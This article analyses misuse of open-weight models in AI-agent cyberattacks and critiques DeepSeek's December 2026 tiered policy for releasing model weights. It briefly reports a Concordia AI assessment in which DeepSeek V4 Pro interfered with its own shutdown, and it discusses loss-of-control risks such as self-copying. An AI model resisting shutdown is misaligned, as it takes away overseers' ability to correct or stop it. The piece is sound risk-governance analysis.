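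Price also helps explain why TeamT5 had recorded no attacks with Kimi K3 by August. The model was more powerful than DeepSeek's, but the researchers believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. K3 therefore did less harm in its first weeks than its exploit scores might suggest. This could change as hosting gets cheaper. Moonshot tried to reduce the cyber skill of K3.1 Pro, but that model also costs less than K3 did.

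It is also unclear whether VAPOR PANDA downloaded a DeepSeek model or paid for access to one through an API. If it used an API, publishing the weights may have made no difference to the attack, and the weak safeguards on the service were the problem. If it ran the weights on its own machines, no company could have seen the attack in its usage records or cut the group off. If the requests went through DeepSeek's servers, its records could confirm this, because one intrusion used enough tokens to stand out.

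The increase in attacks by AI agents also followed the spread of ARTEX more closely than the release of DeepSeek's V4. DeepSeek published V4 in April 2026, but Google's researchers first saw ARTEX in attacks in late August, and CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. However, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017 on 17 October, the day VAPOR PANDA's campaign began, and CrowdStrike's published findings don't identify which DeepSeek model the group used. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, tells Hall she thinks much of the danger lies in the harness around a model. ARTEX's developer withdrew its code in October because of the misuse, but copies continue to circulate, as copies of a model's weights would.

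If DeepSeek had never published a model, by October 2026 VAPOR PANDA could have connected ARTEX to GLM-5.3 or a Qwen model instead, perhaps paying more or getting slightly worse results. By this measure, DeepSeek's own contribution to the harm looks modest. If no developer had published a strong open-weight model, the attackers would have had to use hosted services, whose operators can close accounts, and keep finding ways past their filters. The campaign might still have happened, but probably with fewer targets. Together, the releases therefore appear to have added considerably more harm than any one company would find by examining only its own.

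Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, opposes American restrictions. He told Hall that once capable models are free to download, holding back American developers will not stop attackers elsewhere from getting similar abilities. The argument is reasonable for an American company deciding whether to publish a model weaker than Kimi K3. It applies less well to Moonshot or DeepSeek when their next model would be the strongest open one, because nobody could yet download an equivalent.

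## DeepSeek's December 2026 policy for deciding which weights to release

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published rules for a case Stoica's argument does not cover, where its next model would be stronger than any that people can already download. The rules appear in the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, on the Transparency Center of the company's website. Liang Wenfeng had told investors in May that DeepSeek's strongest models would probably stay open. The policy keeps open weights as the company's normal practice but sets conditions for the most capable models.

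Eight days earlier, Concordia AI had published the assessment in which V4 Pro interfered with its own shutdown. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), an article on the policy by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx, says DeepSeek commissioned that assessment. This supports the earlier report by the Israeli site Ynet.

### Four dangers and two ways to release a model

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation here means using persuasion or deception to change what people do or believe on a large scale. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, and ChinaTechNews reports that it includes a model copying or improving itself. China's standard for public chatbots has no separate category for cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, so DeepSeek has gone beyond the testing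 the law requires.

For each danger, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 distinguishes, for example, between a model that could deceive people but shows no tendency to and one that does deceive them. Separating capability from tendency is most useful for loss of control, because an ordinary user wants an agent that stops when told. It is less useful for cyberattacks with downloaded weights, because an attacker can retrain a model that refuses to help.

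DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and its open weights separately. Approval to offer a model through the website or API does not authorise the company to publish its weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report. For example, DeepSeek's staff could accept the 12% rate of shutdown interference that Concordia found with filters on and approve hosting, but reject the 40% rate without filters and withhold the weights.

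Every model that DeepSeek wants to publish must be tested in all four areas without the service-layer guardrails. Zhidx lists these tests only among the conditions for the middle tier, but 刘 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) both report that they apply to all open-weight candidates. This is a clear improvement on testing the chatbot with its guardrails and then publishing the model without them.

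### The three tiers

In each risk area, DeepSeek compares each candidate with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones.

| Tier | How the candidate compares in that area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Analyse the model against red lines, apply safeguards, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
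| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | Show a safety margin below the red lines, record it internally and get the committee's approval |

A model that is mediocre in general can still be unusually good at one dangerous task, which an overall ranking would hide. Under DeepSeek's system, a model could be rated L1 for biology and L3 for cyberattacks, and the cyberattack rating alone could keep its weights private.

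DeepSeek uses the red-line analysis to estimate how much risk remains after it applies its safeguards, and how far that is from a level it considers unacceptable. For each possible harm, it records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company will not go ahead. It can then pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

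At L2, DeepSeek has to prefer safeguards that keep working after release. This rules out relying on the filters around its hosted service and leaves safeguards built in during training, such as removing harmful text from the data and teaching the model to refuse. The closest existing example is Moonshot's filtering of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which removed only a modest part of that model's skill at attacking software.

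Zhidx also lists measures for open weights that work outside the model. DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about its released models and take complaints through a published contact. It also says its licences and acceptable-use terms will cover all four kinds of harm. ChinaTechNews expects DeepSeek to keep the MIT licence, which places no limits on how people use the software. DeepSeek would therefore have to add terms to the licence, publish separate terms that may not bind people who download the files, or apply the limits only to its own service, and criminals would ignore the terms in any case.

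A staged release could work much like Moonshot's releases of K3 and K3.1 Pro, in which the company sold access for about a week and a half before publishing the weights. During that time, a developer can watch for misuse on its own servers, and software companies can use the model to find flaws and start repairing them. The developer would not learn much about what people do after retraining the weights.

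### Who decides, and what DeepSeek will publish

DeepSeek has set up an AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee to oversee the policy. Its members, at least seven including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can also invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

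ChinaTechNews reports that the staff who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. This should make it harder for a product manager to influence a test result. But the committee that acts on the results includes people from the model and product teams, who have usually spent months preparing the release. Liang controls the company, and it is unclear from the reports whether he can overrule the committee.

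DeepSeek promises a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. The card will confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy and name the risk areas covered. It will also summarise the results, including those of outside evaluators, and give the main conclusions and the reasons for the release. V4's model card, published in April, contained none of this. If DeepSeek keeps the promise, each new model should come with a safety result that meets SemiAnalysis's definition of disclosure, unless the summary is too general.

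### The benefits DeepSeek claims

In the policy, DeepSeek says publishing weights speeds up academic research and encourages economic innovation. Outsiders can inspect a model and check how it behaves. Organisations can run it on their own machines and keep their data under local control. Defenders can also adapt an open model to their needs, which supplements closed systems and makes society less dependent on any one of them.

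The last of these is the most relevant to a risk policy, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in supports it. Research and local control are also well supported, since CrowdStrike needed the weights to trace R1's faulty code to the model.

DeepSeek's reported procedure has no step for deciding whether a particular model's benefits exceed its risks, although ChinaTechNews says that the framework weighs misuse against the benefits to defenders. The tiers depend only on how a candidate compares with other models, and none of the five items that DeepSeek records for each harm is a benefit. The benefits therefore justify only the company's general preference for openness. An advantage of this procedure is that a company can always describe large benefits for a model it wants to release, but doing so cannot move the model into a lower tier.

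### How a rival's release can change the tier

Suppose DeepSeek measures cyber skill on a scale from 0 to 100. All the scores in this table are invented.

| Situation | Best open model | Best closed model | DeepSeek's candidate | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek finishes a model | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| A rival then publishes weights that score 75 | 75 | 80 | 70 | L1 |
| DeepSeek finishes a stronger model | 75 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
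| A closed developer then launches a model that scores 90 | 75 | 90 | 82 | L2 |

The first two rows describe the same candidate file, which would help an attacker equally in both cases. DeepSeek would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval to publish it on Monday, but if the rival published on Tuesday, DeepSeek could release it on Wednesday after an ordinary safety assessment.

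This reasoning is based on marginal risk. On Monday the release would have given attackers 10 points of skill that they could not download anywhere else. By Wednesday they could download a better model, so withholding DeepSeek's would protect few people and send its users to the rival.

The change in the last two rows is harder to defend. The new closed model doesn't give attackers a stronger model to run on their own machines, because its developer still runs it behind filters and account checks. DeepSeek's candidate would still be 7 points ahead of anything attackers could download, yet DeepSeek would no longer have to show a safety margin before publishing it. The closed launch helps defenders, who can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws, but they need time, and DeepSeek could change the tier on the day of the launch. The consequences are smaller than in the first case, because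 an L2 model still needs a red-line analysis.

China's draft export rules have a similar loophole, because a developer could wait for its model to drop out of the global top ten.

### How small steps add up

A relative test can approve a series of releases that add up to a large change, because each company can truthfully report a small step and none has to account for the total.

DeepSeek's L1 releases can't cause this increase by themselves, because an L1 model is always weaker than the best open one. It comes from L2 and L3 releases and from companies that have no such policy. But L1 lets DeepSeek release stronger models as the best open model improves, without repeating the red-line analysis.

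Suppose DeepSeek's experts had set the cyber red line at 72. The rival's open model, at 75, would already be past it. A new DeepSeek model that scored 74 would also be past it, but would fall in L1, where the policy does not call for an analysis against the line. DeepSeek would therefore skip the check when open models were already dangerous by its own standard. The general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk might still prevent the release, if the ordinary safety assessment were thorough enough to detect the risk.

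The second release would do less harm than the first, but the harm might not be small. In 2026 hackers preferred DeepSeek's models to the stronger Kimi K3, which TeamT5 believed was too expensive for them. A slightly weaker model at a much lower price could let many more people carry out the same kinds of attack. Zhidx describes the L1 test as a comparison of risk, while 刘 and ITHome describe it as a comparison of capability. If DeepSeek does compare risk, it could treat a cheap model as more dangerous than a stronger but expensive one, which it could not do by comparing test scores alone.

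With ten similar open models, an attacker also has ten sets of safeguards to try. The attacker needs to find a flaw in only one, and that flaw will last because, as Struppek and colleagues stress, developers cannot patch released copies.

DeepSeek has partly anticipated the problem by recording each model's cumulative contribution to a harm as well as its marginal one. Kapoor and colleagues' framework doesn't require the cumulative figure, and recording it means that somebody in the company has to consider the total. But the figure doesn't affect the tier, and none of the reports includes a threshold above which it would stop a release.

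A fixed baseline would give stronger protection. DeepSeek could compare every candidate with the best open model of December 2026 as well as with the latest one. In the example, the model that scored 70 would still be 10 points above the fixed baseline after the rival's release, so it would still get a full analysis. But DeepSeek might then withhold models that add almost nothing to what attackers have, and lose customers without making anyone safer. An easier change would be to keep the tiers but analyse every candidate against the red lines, including those in L1. This would add little work, since DeepSeek already has to test all of them without guardrails.

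### The choice of tests

The tier also depends on which test DeepSeek uses. If it were deciding today whether to release V4.1 Flash, the strongest open rival would be Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own exploit test, V4.1 Flash scored 85.7 and K3.1 Pro 81.0, which would put V4.1 Flash in at least L2. On Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, V4.1 Flash scored 57 and K3.1 Pro 64, which would put V4.1 Flash in L1. A cautious company would use the higher tier whenever good tests disagree.

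GPT-6 Astra scored 100 on ExploitBench, another exploit test, so a candidate for open release could reach L3 on that test only with a perfect score. A model that scored 97 would probably be nearly as dangerous but would be in L2. DeepSeek would need harder tests to tell two such models apart.

Refusals by closed models have the opposite effect. When a company tests a rival's model through its public API, the model may refuse some cyber tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Moonshot's coding test. The best closed models would then seem less capable than they are, and more of DeepSeek's candidates would count as L3, which errs on the side of caution.

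DeepSeek could also lower a model's tier by weakening it. In the first row of the invented example, removing attack material from the training data might reduce the candidate's score from 70 to 58, just below the best open model's score, which would put it in L1. This is a good outcome if the reduction lasts, but if an attacker could regain 3 points with a little retraining, the model would belong in L2. The reports describe tests with the external guardrails off, which is the right way to find out what an ordinary user can get from the model, but they don't mention tests after the kind of retraining a determined attacker could do.

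### Red lines without numbers

The relative tiers matter more because the red lines are not firm. DeepSeek says the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to a quotation in Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek took the categories from version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and sets no fixed numerical limits.

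Judgement is unavoidable because nobody knows what benchmark score corresponds to a serious attack on a power grid, but it leaves much room for disagreement. For example, according to the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks with some initial help. One expert might say this crosses a red line, because many clinics and schools have such networks. Another might say the line is an attack on a well-defended target, which K3 had not shown it could carry out. The company would choose between these defensible views.

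The safety margin has the same weakness. DeepSeek must record it internally but has not promised to publish the analysis, and the reports give no minimum size. Outsiders will learn from the model card that the company thought the margin was adequate, but not how close the decision was. They will learn nothing from models that DeepSeek holds back unless it explains why.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because an attacker could learn from a full analysis of a model's biological risks which steps the model is good at. DeepSeek could still publish the test scores, the scores of the models it used for comparison and the resulting tier. Concordia AI or another evaluator could then check the tier by running the same tests. Using more than one evaluator would be better, because Concordia helped write the framework that DeepSeek draws on and has also worked for the company.

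### The case for the policy and a Western comparison

The policy's main strength is that it applies before the weights are public. China's chatbot rules require tests when a company offers a service, and the draft export rules would give many releases an automatic licence. DeepSeek has committed to test the version that people will download, say who must approve it, and publish a reason each time. Outsiders can check some of these commitments. For example, DeepSeek would break one if it released its next model without a statement in the model card.

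Relative tiers are also more practical than fixed limits. DeepSeek can run the comparison quickly with existing tests and leave most of its models open without a long debate about each. Fixed limits can also become meaningless. For example, a developer that refused to publish any model scoring above 50 would achieve very little once three competitors had published models that scored 60.

The best Western comparison is OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss. There are few others, because the companies with the strongest closed models rarely publish weights. Like DeepSeek, OpenAI compared its candidate with open models and a stronger closed one, but it first retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, and it published the results. Based on those results, DeepSeek's tiers would probably have placed gpt-oss in L2 for biology. OpenAI's method was stricter about what an attacker might do with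 the weights, but DeepSeek's policy is a commitment that covers future releases.

DeepSeek's policy also includes something like the promise companies made in Seoul in 2024 to decide in advance which risks they would not accept. DeepSeek now has red lines and says it will not release a model whose risk is unacceptable. The Chinese industry commitments required neither. However, the Seoul companies agreed to publish their thresholds, and DeepSeek's are too loosely defined for an outsider to apply.

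American companies have more practice in publishing such assessments. Sarah Sun, director of the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, told DigiTimes (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish risk reports, partly to help them raise money. The same article relayed a report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of its models' most serious risks without disclosing what it covered. DeepSeek's public policy and its promise to publish summaries are a considerable change from that.

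### Early reactions

Most early reports stressed that DeepSeek has not withheld the weights of any model. Kommersant's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом* (2026), a Russian report that draws on Bloomberg, noted that the company will not necessarily withhold any in the future either. The policy is therefore untested so far.

刘 doubted that companies would keep voluntary safety promises when these conflicted with commercial interests. Zhidx asked whether DeepSeek would keep testing without guardrails, how it would quantify a safety margin, and whether it could react in time to signs of danger after a release. The last question is the hardest because DeepSeek cannot withdraw a faulty model once it has released the weights.

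There was less agreement about why DeepSeek acted. Actualno called the policy a direct result of a change of attitude in China, citing the past year's more capable agents and the official AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September. 刘 discussed it alongside recent announcements by American companies. OpenAI had said on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. The timing fits both explanations. It also fits the simpler explanation that DeepSeek needed to answer questions that Concordia's findings were about to raise.

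The business magazine Inc. Russia (2026) also pointed to a commercial motive, observing that corporate customers might come to depend on DeepSeek's cloud service if it kept its strongest models closed. Customers that must keep confidential data on their own machines would have to turn to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others. Alibaba had already closed Qwen4-Max by then, so these customers would have fewer alternatives than the article suggests.

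A company is most likely to reach L3 when its model is good enough to sell at a high price, which is also when publishing the weights would cost it most. If DeepSeek withheld such a model and cited its red lines, customers and competitors could not tell whether the reason was danger or revenue, because the safety margin is unpublished. They could make a better guess if a rival released a stronger open model, since the policy would then move DeepSeek's model to L1. If the company still kept it closed, the reason would more likely be commercial.
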